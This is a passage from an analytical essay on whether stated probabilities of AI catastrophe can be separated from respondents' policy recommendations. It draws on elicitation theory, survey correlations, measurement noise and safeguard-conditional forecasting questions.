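The equation also shows how a high probability can go with a weak recommendation. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% but believes that only 40% of it can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate just a fiftieth of that removable part. Her best budget is zero. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% but shares Jones's baseline assumptions should want to spend 2.7% of GDP every year. A reader who expected recommendations to follow probabilities might suspect the first person of exaggerating the risk, when she only believes that spending would do little to reduce it.

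Jones ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When he drew the risk from 0% to 10% instead, five times as high on average, the mean budget rose to 20.7%. Keeping the original risks but counting the lives of one future generation raised it to 18.4%. So a fairly modest concern for people not yet born raises the recommended budget nearly as much as a fivefold increase in the risk.

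Current spending matters because most surveys ask whether society should do more than it does now. DT Next put current spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. When spending is that close to zero, anyone who shares his baseline assumptions and puts the risk above about 0.24% should answer "more". If society were already spending 15.8% of GDP, someone who puts the risk at 1% should say that is enough. In the baseline case, ten years at that level removes two-thirds of the removable risk, so another dollar would do only a third as much good as the first.

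Jones set out to find a budget for a given risk, not to infer anyone's beliefs, so none of this is a criticism of him. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. A respondent who recommends "more safety research" has to guess at the same quantities, usually in a few seconds and without writing the guesses down.

### Why betting doesn't reveal the credence

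If we can't infer B's credence from her recommendation, perhaps we could find it by making her bet. People who exaggerate tend to become more careful when exaggerating costs them money. If a bet revealed that her credence was 1.2%, we could compare it with her stated 10% and calculate that her k is 9.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti hoped to measure beliefs in this way, using bets, promissory notes (tickets that pay out if an event happens) or scoring rules. He knew that a person's attitude to risk could distort her answers. An expert who strongly dislikes risk might report a probability near 50%, because that earns her nearly the same payment whether or not the event happens. He addressed this by keeping the payments small, since few people worry about losing a few cents.

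Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that small payments are enough only if the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from the event (the no-stakes condition).

Suppose an AI engineer believes there is a 10% chance of a serious AI accident in the next five years. She will have $200,000 if there is no accident and $50,000 if there is one, because her shares would collapse. If the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her wealth, it is worth four times as much to her after an accident. Someone pays her a few cents for her forecast, based on its Brier score. A higher forecast pays her more if there is an accident, which is when she needs the money more, so she does best by multiplying her odds by four. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, and she reports 31%.

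Making the payments even smaller changes nothing, because an extra cent is also worth four times as much to her after an accident. The formula is the same as for the loss ratio, with 4 in place of k. Yet she may not care whether her report alarms or reassures anybody. So even if we paid B and she reported more than 1.2%, we couldn't tell how much of the excess came from her investments.

Kadane and colleagues also mention particularly extreme results for a market in equilibrium. To see how a market could cause trouble, suppose a ticket that pays $1 after an accident costs 20 cents, and two traders with $100 each value money as the engineer does. One thinks the chance of an accident is 10%, and the other thinks it is 40%. The first sells tickets until he would have $50 after an accident and $112.50 otherwise. The second buys them until she would have $200 after an accident and $75 otherwise.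 Neither then wants to trade any more at 20 cents, so both will respond to a small extra bet as if they believed the chance was 20%. The extra bet therefore can't reveal their beliefs, even though those beliefs affected how much they bought or sold.

Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, studied these distortions using theory and an experiment. They examined how scoring rules bias reports when the payments increase, when the respondent has a financial stake in the event, and when she can hedge her prediction by taking another action. They found complex distortions, which would be difficult to correct for in a survey.

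### When the event changes what money is worth

An event can change how much someone values money even if it doesn't make her richer or poorer. Economists call such preferences state-dependent. For example, an extra dollar might be worth much more to an elderly man if he falls ill, because he would have to pay for care.

Suppose a man is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if he falls ill this year and one that pays $25 if he stays well. If a dollar is worth the same to him in either case, he must believe that the odds of falling ill are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If a dollar is worth four times as much to him when he is ill, the odds must be 1 to 16, or 5.9%. His choice is the same under both assumptions, so it reveals only the product of the odds and the relative value of a dollar when he is ill. For the same reason, Jones can reach 8.3% of GDP by two routes.

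Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proved that we can recover both quantities if we also know what the man would prefer under a hypothetical set of probabilities, and if those preferences are consistent with his actual ones. For example, we could ask him to imagine that his chance of falling ill is 50%, and then ask what payment if he stays well would be as good as $100 if he falls ill. If he says $400, a dollar must be worth four times as much to him when he is ill. We can then infer from his real choice that he believes his chance of falling ill is 5.9%.

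*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that Schmeidler and colleagues let the researcher choose the hypothetical probability arbitrarily, so their system doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The paper defends another set of axioms, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee one. It also argues that the probabilities derived from these axioms correctly describe a person's beliefs even when his preferences appear not to depend on the event. The elderly man's preferences could easily appear that way, since he prefers more money to less whether he is ill or well. The usual method would then assign him a belief of 20%.

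A later version of the theory, in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), uses preferences over lotteries that determine both the event and the prize, such as a 30% chance of being ill with $100. People can only imagine making these choices too, because no researcher can arrange for someone to fall ill with a chosen probability. The theory therefore offers a way to identify the loss function, but it involves asking people more than a pair of questions.

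### Nobody collects after extinction

Extinction is the most extreme case of state-dependence. A forecaster who cares only about prizes should put its probability at 0%, and likewise neither A nor B should pay anything for a ticket worth $1 million if humanity dies out. Judged by their bets alone, both would seem to believe extinction is impossible.

Economists have designed ways to measure people's beliefs about more ordinary events in which they have a stake. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) describes an experiment for people whose preferences depend on the event. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) deals with people whose existing stakes the researcher can't see. One of its methods relies on a limit to how much anyone can value a prize, and the other works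 out the person's stakes from her earlier choices. But if the event is extinction, even the largest prize is worthless, and knowing her finances in detail wouldn't change that.

Paying respondents first partly solves this problem. Someone could lend each of them $100 today, to be repaid with a bonus in 2100 if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, A should be willing to promise up to $111, because he sees a 10% chance that he will never have to pay. B should promise no more than about $101. The $10 difference would reflect their different beliefs. But interest of 1% a year would more than double the debt by 2100, so a slight disagreement about the rate would hide that difference. Most respondents also expect to be dead by then and may not much care what their estates owe.

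### What a pair can still rule out

The argument so far shows that many, but not necessarily all, combinations of p, k and R fit the same pair of answers. Defenders of paired questions can reply that a single pair can refute sufficiently extreme claims about respondents.

Suppose a respondent states a 10% risk and recommends spending 1% of GDP on AI safety for ten years, which would cost each American about $8,500. If she values a life at $10 million and counts only people alive today, R is at most about 1,200, even if the spending would remove the whole risk. So she should recommend the programme only if she believes the risk is at least 0.085%, which means her k is at most about 130. She could still be exaggerating a great deal, but a critic who says she really believes the risk is one in a million is wrong, because that would require a k of about 111,000.

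This reply assumes that she decides by expected value and answers the action question sincerely, though someone who exaggerates her probability to get attention may exaggerate her recommendation too. It also assumes a limit on how large she thinks the loss is. If she counts the lives of future generations as a thousand times more important in total than the lives of everyone alive today, a probability of one in a million is just enough to justify the programme. Many people who worry about extinction give great weight to future generations, so that assumption is least likely to hold for the respondents whom critics most often suspect of exaggerating.

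A refusal can also be informative. If someone states 10% and thinks that a measure would avert losses worth 50 times its cost, but opposes it anyway, she seems to believe less than 2%. Her k would then be at least 5.4. Here too we need to know R, which the pollster would have to ask about separately, and we have to assume that she has no other objection, such as that the measure would be unjust or that governments would abuse it.

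Differences between groups or over time may also be informative when the levels aren't, since a constant k doesn't affect the factor by which the odds change. If everyone in a group has B's k of 9 and their stated probability rises from 10% to 20%, their credence rises only from 1.2% to 2.7%, but the stated odds and the odds they believe both grow by a factor of 2.25.

This works even if k differs from person to person. The logarithm of a person's stated odds is the logarithm of the odds she believes plus the logarithm of her k. If the average logarithm of k stays the same, any change in the average logarithm of stated odds must come from people's beliefs. Surveys usually publish medians or means of the probabilities instead, and this isn't generally true of those. The method also fails for respondents who answer 0% or 100%, because the logarithm of their odds is infinite.

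Comparing recommendations from two groups, or from the same group at two dates, also requires assuming that their views are similar on how much the proposed measure would achieve, what it would cost, how much others are already spending and how much future people matter. That assumption is doubtful for AI experts and superforecasters. An AI expert may know of promising research that a superforecaster has never heard of, or may have tried an approach and found that it doesn't work. The two groups could therefore make the same recommendation because a difference in their credences cancels out a difference in their opinions of safety research.

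The assumption that k stays constant is probably safest over short, uneventful periods, when there is also little change to explain. After a widely reported AI accident, researchers might well become more worried. They might also expect more interest from journalists and fear being quoted as having called the risk negligible. Their credences and loss ratios would then rise together, and the increase in their stated odds would be the product of the two.

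## Whether the two answers move together within the same people

As a group, the leaders at the February 2026 summit gave high probabilities but slightly favoured fewer resources for addressing misaligned AI. That doesn't show whether the most worried leaders wanted the most caution.

Group percentages can leave unclear how the two answers are related within the same people. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 70% wanted more safety research. If the people who got each question had similar views, these percentages are consistent with any of the patterns below.

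| Probability given to extremely bad outcomes | Share wanting more research, strongest possible link | Share wanting more research, no link | Share wanting more research, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 29% | 70% | 100% |
| 5% or more | 100% | 70% | 48% |

In the last column, the less worried researchers are more in favor of safety research. That seems unlikely, but the two percentages don't rule it out. We need to know whether people who give higher probabilities also recommend more action, and whether a person who changes one answer also changes the other.

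### What each view predicts

People who think the two answers can diverge still expect them to be correlated. A recommendation depends on p × R, where p is the credence and R is the ratio of averted loss to cost. People with higher credences should therefore recommend more action on average, but disagreement about R will weaken the correlation.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose a survey asks how strongly people recommend some measure, and the strength of their recommendation rises with the logarithm of p × R. Assume that credences are low enough for odds and probabilities to be nearly the same, and that people disagree about R only because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Assume also that, on a logarithmic scale, their estimates of R vary as much as their credences do, and that the two are unrelated.

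Credences then account for half of the variation in recommendations. If everyone states what they believe, the correlation between the logarithm of their stated odds and the strength of their recommendation is √0.5, or 0.71. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one answer predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that they have no tendency to rise together.)

If people's views of the stakes affect the probabilities they state, the correlation between the two answers could rise or fall. The next table assumes that wherever the loss ratio k differs between people, its logarithm varies as much as their credences do.

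| How people state their probabilities | Correlation with the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Everyone states their credence | 0.71 |
| Everyone has the same k, such as 5 | 0.71 |
| k varies for reasons unrelated to the loss | 0.50 |
| k is proportional to how bad the person thinks the loss would be | 1.00 |

In the third row, people differ in how much they dread understating risks, which distorts their stated probabilities without affecting what they recommend. In the last row, each person multiplies her probability by the size of the loss before stating it, so her number already includes everything that goes into her recommendation. A very close match between the two answers would therefore be suspicious, because they should match less closely among honest people who disagree about the stakes.

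A moderate positive correlation is consistent with all three views. People who think a pair of answers can't identify the loss function would add that honest people who all agree about R would produce even a correlation of 1.00.

The views differ more clearly about how one person's answers change. New evidence that AI systems are hard to control should raise a respondent's stated probability and make her recommendation more cautious, whether or not she exaggerates. If she instead starts to care about future generations while her opinion of the evidence stays the same, her recommendation should still become more cautious, but her stated probability should rise only if it reflects the stakes as well as her beliefs.

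### The same audience, twice in one evening

In their Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares asked the same people both questions before and after an event on 11 March 2026. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a conversation of about 35 minutes in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers for 89 of them.

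Both answers rose. The mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, and the share who agreed at all rose from 93% to 96%.

The people who raised their probability may not be the people who raised their priority answer, so we can't conclude that people asked for more because they became more worried. Of the 89, 29 chose a higher probability range after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 stayed where they were. The percentages imply that about 65 people strongly agreed with the priority statement beforehand and about 76 afterwards, so at least 11 moved up to "strongly agree". Anywhere from none to all of those 11 could be among the 29 who raised their probability.

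Kestin and Soares had the data to settle whether the two answers move together within the same people, but they give no correlation between shifts in probability and shifts in priority. They do report that shifts in probability correlated with shifts in confidence (0.29) and with how much people had already heard about the subject (−0.38).

The closest evidence is a chart that divides the audience by prior familiarity. On all three questions, upward shifts became less common as familiarity increased. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their probability and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered it. Newcomers moved more on both questions, which is mild evidence that the answers move together, but the newcomers who changed one answer may not be the ones who changed the other.

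Even a person-by-person correlation would have been hard to interpret, because only about 24 people could have given a higher answer to the priority question the second time. If the 29 people who raised their probability were spread evenly through the audience, about 21 of them already strongly agreed, and only about 8 could have raised their priority answer. Those 21 might have become much keener on action without the survey recording it.

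The probability ranges also hide some changes. A move from 41% to 59% stays within one range, while a move from 59% to 61% counts as a shift. Kestin and Soares calculated the means by placing each person at the midpoint of their range, so the rise of 6.4 points is approximate.

The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same priority statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A less committed audience could have shifted more on that question. Some people may also have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the speaker, although the polling was anonymous.

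Before the event, 57% of the audience put the risk at 40% or higher and 73% strongly agreed with the priority statement, so at least 16% must have strongly agreed while putting the risk below 40%. These people evidently didn't think extinction had to be likely to be a priority.

Kestin and Soares take the correlation with confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. Weber's used-car model gives this some support, because in it fear of a mistake distorts an estimate more when the range of plausible values is wide. If fear had been inflating the numbers, people who became surer of their estimates should have had less room to inflate them, yet their stated probabilities tended to rise. But a vivid talk can make people both more frightened and more confident. Since this one covered both how bad the outcome would be and how likely it was, we can't tell which of the two changed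 anyone's answer.

### Two clusters of experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly examined how each expert's opinions related to one another. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Roughly a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship that also funded the survey.

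Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, including that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated" and that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. Field also asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

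The answers fell into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that the risks are overstated, that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they wanted more caution. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built. According to Field, the link between preferred timing and views on the seriousness of the risk was among the strongest in the data.

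This is better evidence than two group averages, because it shows that the same experts who take the risk more seriously also recommend going more slowly. We would expect this if they base their recommendations on their probability estimates, since someone who thinks an off-switch will work has reason to expect fewer catastrophes and to see less need for delay. But we would also expect it if people who think the stakes are enormous exaggerate the risk, or if some respondents just like or dislike AI in general and answer every question accordingly.

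Despite the title, Field didn't ask anyone for a probability. The statement that the risk is overstated measures a person's position relative to what other people claim. Two experts who both believe the risk is 1% might answer differently, one agreeing because she keeps hearing 10% and the other disagreeing because his colleagues all say zero.

Differences between professions may also explain part of the pattern. On average, safety researchers rated the statement that risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All three groups leaned towards saying that technical researchers should be concerned, with averages of 4.71, 3.95 and 3.71 respectively. A few safety researchers at one end of the scale can strengthen the correlation across the whole sample even if the two answers are only loosely related among everyone else.

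Some respondents combined opinions that Field's two outlooks would separate. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These opinions are consistent, because a risk can be smaller than people claim and still deserve attention. It is harder to explain why at least 19% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". They may have been thinking of other catastrophes, such as a terrorist using today's AI, or they may have clicked through the list quickly.

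Field emphasises familiarity with safety concepts and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated.

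A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people, and causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. If reading does change minds, it could also affect the two answers separately, so that they rise together even though neither change caused the other. For example, an expert who learns about scalable oversight might raise her credence because she now sees how oversight can fail, and recommend more research because she has heard of promising methods.

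Field tried to change people's opinions by giving each person one of four short texts at random, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If a text had made its readers more worried, Field could have checked whether they also recommended more caution. But opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts' effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

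### The table that AI Impacts' data could fill

AI Impacts' 2023 survey could provide a much better test because it has numerical probabilities and a far larger sample. But nobody seems to have published a table that sorts its respondents by stated probability and shows what each group recommended. Grace and colleagues report the two kinds of answer separately. In December 2024, AI Impacts announced a new analysis of the data by Tom Adamczewski in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, along with open-source code that could help anyone who wants to combine the two.

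The table would have a row for each range of probability given to extremely bad outcomes, such as 0%, up to 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–25% and above 25%. Its columns would be the five answers on safety research, from "much less" to "much more". It could include about 1,329 people. If we split them into just two groups, at 5%, we could distinguish a gap of about five percentage points in support for more research from chance. Estimates for the narrower ranges would be less precise, but they could show whether support rises steadily with probability or jumps at some point. We would expect a jump if many people had similar break-even probabilities.

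A second table would do the same for the preferred speed of AI progress. It would also need to be split by the probability each person gave to extremely good outcomes, because 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremes. A researcher who expects either a disaster or an extremely good outcome has strong reasons both to slow down and to speed up. Putting her in the same row as someone who expects either a disaster or little change could make the link between risk and caution look weaker than it is.

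*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 59.8% of respondents who thought current regulation was not strict enough expressed strong concern, compared with 28.7% of those who thought it appropriate. The difference is large, but these answers are ambiguous in the same way as AI Impacts' concern ratings. The results also depend heavily on which action question is asked. Even among people who thought regulation was too strict, 72.9% supported legal requirements for AI, so a survey that asked only about legal requirements would have found much less disagreement.

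Anyone who makes the tables should work from the individual answers, not Grace and colleagues' appendix, because two tables in the appendix appear to conflict. One shows that 71% of researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. The other gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. Either the tables divide people differently or one contains a mistake.

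### How noise weakens the link

Careless answers alone can make a strong relation look weak, which statisticians call attenuation. So a weak relation in the table wouldn't by itself show that researchers don't base their recommendations on their probabilities, or that their stated probabilities aren't sincere.

A researcher who says 5% today might say 10% next week without having learned anything new, because she rounds differently or remembers another argument. The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people, so a reliability of 0.5 means that half of the variation is noise.

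Suppose the share of people who recommend a pause in AI development rises by 20 points for every 10 points of credence. If stated probabilities have a reliability of 0.5, two groups whose stated probabilities differ by 10 points differ in credence by only about 5 points on average. The rest of the gap is noise, because people who happened to answer too high are more likely to end up in the higher group. Support for a pause will therefore differ by about 10 points between the groups, half the 20 points that a true 10-point difference in credence would produce.

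Correlations shrink by the square root of the reliability:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first answer × reliability of the second)

In the earlier model, honest people had a correlation of 0.71 between stated probability and recommendation. If their probabilities have a reliability of 0.5 and their recommendations are free of noise, the measured correlation will be 0.71 × √0.5, or 0.50. People who answer without noise but whose k varies for reasons unrelated to the loss have the same correlation, because on a logarithmic scale, variation in k between people shifts stated odds up and down just as random error does. If honest people's recommendations also have a reliability of 0.5, their measured correlation drops to 0.35.

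Noise distorts before-and-after comparisons even more. If true credences and the noise in each survey both have a variance of 1, each survey has a reliability of 0.5. If people's true credences before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the real changes have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The noise in the two surveys adds up to a variance of 2. The reliability of the measured change is then 0.4/2.4, or one-sixth, which shrinks any correlation with it to about 41% of its true size. The measured changes in the Harvard audience were probably more reliable than this, because people who answer the same question twice in one evening can remember their first answer.

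Researchers can reduce noise by asking about the same thing several times. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI down by averaging agreement with three statements, one of which opposed slowing it down, so that someone who agrees with everything wouldn't get a high score. If each statement has a reliability of 0.5 and the errors are unrelated, averaging three cuts the noise to a third and raises the reliability to 0.75.

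AI Impacts' data allow something similar for probabilities, because every respondent was supposed to get two questions about extreme outcomes. The correlation between the two answers roughly indicates how noisy they are, although the questions differ enough that even a careful person might answer them differently. This would help separate carelessness from exaggeration, because someone with a k of 5 will probably inflate both answers, and her exaggeration would then count as a lasting difference rather than as noise. If the link to recommendations stayed weak after correcting for noise, the explanation would have to be differences in k or, just as plausibly, in what people think safety research can achieve.

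### Investors who hardly act on their forecasts

A study of investors shows how weak the link between people's expectations and their actions can be. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) surveyed a large panel of wealthy individual investors about their expectations and matched the answers with records of what they owned, when they traded and how often they logged in. An investor who expects the return on stocks to be one percentage point higher holds only about 0.7 percentage points more of her portfolio in stocks, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *How Strongly Do Expectations about Returns Affect Portfolio Choice?* (2019).

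Standard theory predicts a far stronger response. In the textbook model, the best share to hold in stocks is their expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the variance of returns. If her risk aversion is 4 and returns have a standard deviation of 20%, one extra percentage point of expected return should raise her share by 0.01/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points, about nine times the investors' actual response.

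Noise in the survey answers can't easily explain a gap that large. With a reliability of 0.5, the true response would be 1.4 points instead of 0.7. Noise alone could shrink a true response of 6.25 to 0.7 only if the reliability were about 0.11, meaning almost nine-tenths of the variation in people's forecasts was noise. But Giglio and colleagues found that differences between investors' beliefs were large and persistent, which is hard to reconcile with that much noise.

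Inattention and inertia seem to be a large part of the explanation. The response varied with investors' wealth, confidence and attention, and with how often they traded. In the published 2021 version, Giglio and colleagues report that changes in investors' beliefs didn't predict when they would trade, but when they did trade, their beliefs affected whether they bought or sold and how much. Investors apparently meant what they had said in the survey, even if they had done nothing about it for months.

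Inertia should matter less for an AI researcher answering a survey than for an investor, because she can change her recommendation with one click. But she may have settled on "more safety research" years ago and never reconsidered it as her probability estimate changed. Her recommendation would then respond as little to her current estimate as a rarely checked portfolio does to its owner's current beliefs, even if she had inflated neither answer.

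The investors who gave a higher probability to a rare economic disaster also expected lower returns, and when the same person's disaster probability rose, her expected return tended to fall. Their disaster forecasts were therefore connected to their other beliefs, even though their portfolios responded little to what they expected.

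## Question designs that would tell the explanations apart

If stated probabilities are hard to interpret, perhaps surveys should drop them and ask only what to do. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) makes an argument about pandemics that lends this some support. A few extreme outbreaks account for most pandemic deaths, so the average of past outbreaks is a poor guide to the next one, and a small error in a probability can mean a huge error in expected harm. The paper argues that uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, as when a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane.

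Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, have similar doubts but draw a less cautious conclusion. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from, so they think governments can't use guesses about its probability to justify burdensome restrictions. They prefer policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. A commenter, Englander, asked whether the uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions, since someone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

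In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply to Taleb and colleagues that society can't guard against every imagined danger. Taleb and colleagues concede that some risk claims are frivolous, but sorting those from the serious ones takes a judgment of probability, even if nobody writes it down. Tetlock and colleagues would have forecasters estimate probabilities and policymakers decide what probability should raise the alarm. They admit that nobody knows how far training can improve estimates of very rare events. In another report published the same month, Tetlock and two co-authors grant that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing usable forecasts of existential risk.

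Adding questions would be better than dropping the one about probability, because disagreements would be harder to understand without it. A survey that covered only recommended action would show that Taleb favours precaution and that Narayanan and Kapoor resist restrictions, but not whether they disagree about the danger or about the downsides of guarding against it.

### The risk with and without a safeguard

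Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments do nothing, and a 2% chance if they require a certain safeguard. If she is 90% sure that they will require it, her overall probability is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

If she later becomes only 10% sure, her overall probability rises to 18.2%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. She has the same reason to recommend the safeguard in both cases. A reader who saw only her 3.8% might think she was calling for strict rules against a danger she considered small.

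Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament counted on other people's caution. Hadshar's list of arguments for low risk includes the claims that people will see the danger and so won't give AI control over critical systems, and that regulation will work. Others expected regulation to fail. Two participants who agreed about AI could therefore have given different forecasts because they disagreed about whether regulation would work.

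Taleb and colleagues describe the same difficulty with pandemic forecasts. In June 2020, Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease official, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They argue that nobody should judge this warning by its accuracy, because it described what could happen if people didn't act.

A survey can avoid the problem by asking for two probabilities, one assuming a named safeguard and one assuming its absence. The Harvard survey asked for only one of these, telling people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The probability without the safeguard is the p to use in the rule for acting, and the proportional drop from that probability to the one with the safeguard is f, the fraction of the risk that the safeguard would remove.

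At low probabilities, the percentage drop in stated risk is fairly accurate even if the respondent exaggerates. Suppose she believes the risk is 2% without the safeguard and 1% with it, and her loss ratio k is 5. She states 9.3% and 4.8%, a drop of 48%, which is close to the 50% she believes. At higher probabilities, the drop can mislead. If she believes 50% and 25%, she states 83% and 62.5%, a drop of only 25%. We then have to compare the odds with and without the safeguard, because a constant k cancels out of their ratio.

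In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. They gave one estimate assuming that governments and organisations add no AI-specific safeguards, and another assuming that these bodies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the mean estimates for five of the risks.

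| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic efforts | Fraction of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These experts evidently thought that fairly modest efforts would remove a large part of each risk, but the survey didn't specify the efforts. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. We therefore know roughly what f is, but not which programme it applies to or what that programme would cost.

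Experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts. The question format may have contributed to this, because experts divided 100 points among five severity levels. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may still put a few points on the top level to avoid leaving it empty.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) specified the safeguards in their questions. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and fell back to 0.4% on the further assumption that AI companies protected their models against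 jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and that the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Those two medians imply that the safeguards would remove 68% of the risk. The true figure may be higher, because the experts who gave 1.25% assumed the new capability but not the absence of safeguards. An expert who holds both median views and thinks there is an even chance that companies and governments would adopt the safeguards anyway must put the risk without them at 2.1%, since the average of 2.1% and 0.4% is 1.25%. By her estimates, the safeguards would remove 81% of the risk. A survey should spell out both conditions, one in which the safeguards are adopted and one in which nobody adopts them.

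Conditional answers also let researchers check whether people revise their forecasts when a condition comes true. The median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which most participants didn't expect until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Participants who stood by their earlier answers should then have raised their overall forecasts considerably. But new evidence can also suggest that the risk is lower. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their 2028 forecasts after seeing the results of a randomized trial of AI assistance in the laboratory.

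Policy-conditional questions can mislead if respondents treat the policy as evidence about the risk. Governments might be most likely to adopt strict safeguards after a frightening accident, so a respondent asked to assume such safeguards may infer that AI is more dangerous than she thought. The question should therefore ask her to imagine that governments impose the safeguard next month for unrelated reasons. An advocate may also have a different k for each answer, exaggerating the risk without her favourite safeguard and understating the risk that would remain with it. If she inflates both answers equally, comparing them won't reveal the exaggeration.

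### The probability at which the advice changes

Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in 2019 if he had raised his probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. For any particular measure, such as stockpiling masks, the answer depends on whether his break-even probability, the lowest at which he would think the measure worth taking, lay between 1% and 10%. Researchers can ask experts for this number directly: "What is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which you would still recommend this measure?" The answer reflects the expert's views on the loss from a catastrophe and the measure's cost and effectiveness, so researchers don't need to ask about each separately.

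Medicine has used thresholds like this for decades. Suppose a treatment does a sick patient an amount of good B and does a healthy patient an amount of harm H. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, the doctor should treat when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when p is above

H/(B + H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, included the option of testing the patient first, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and otherwise order the test and follow its result. Suppose that the test detects 90% of sick patients, wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones and does a twentieth as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. With the same treatment as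 before, the lower threshold is 1.8% and the upper one is 47%.

Safety research is partly a way to find out how dangerous AI is. If it is inexpensive and informative, people who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 45% should both ask for more of it. This is another reason why the popularity of safety research among AI researchers is weak evidence of their credences, and why we would learn more by asking them about a pause.

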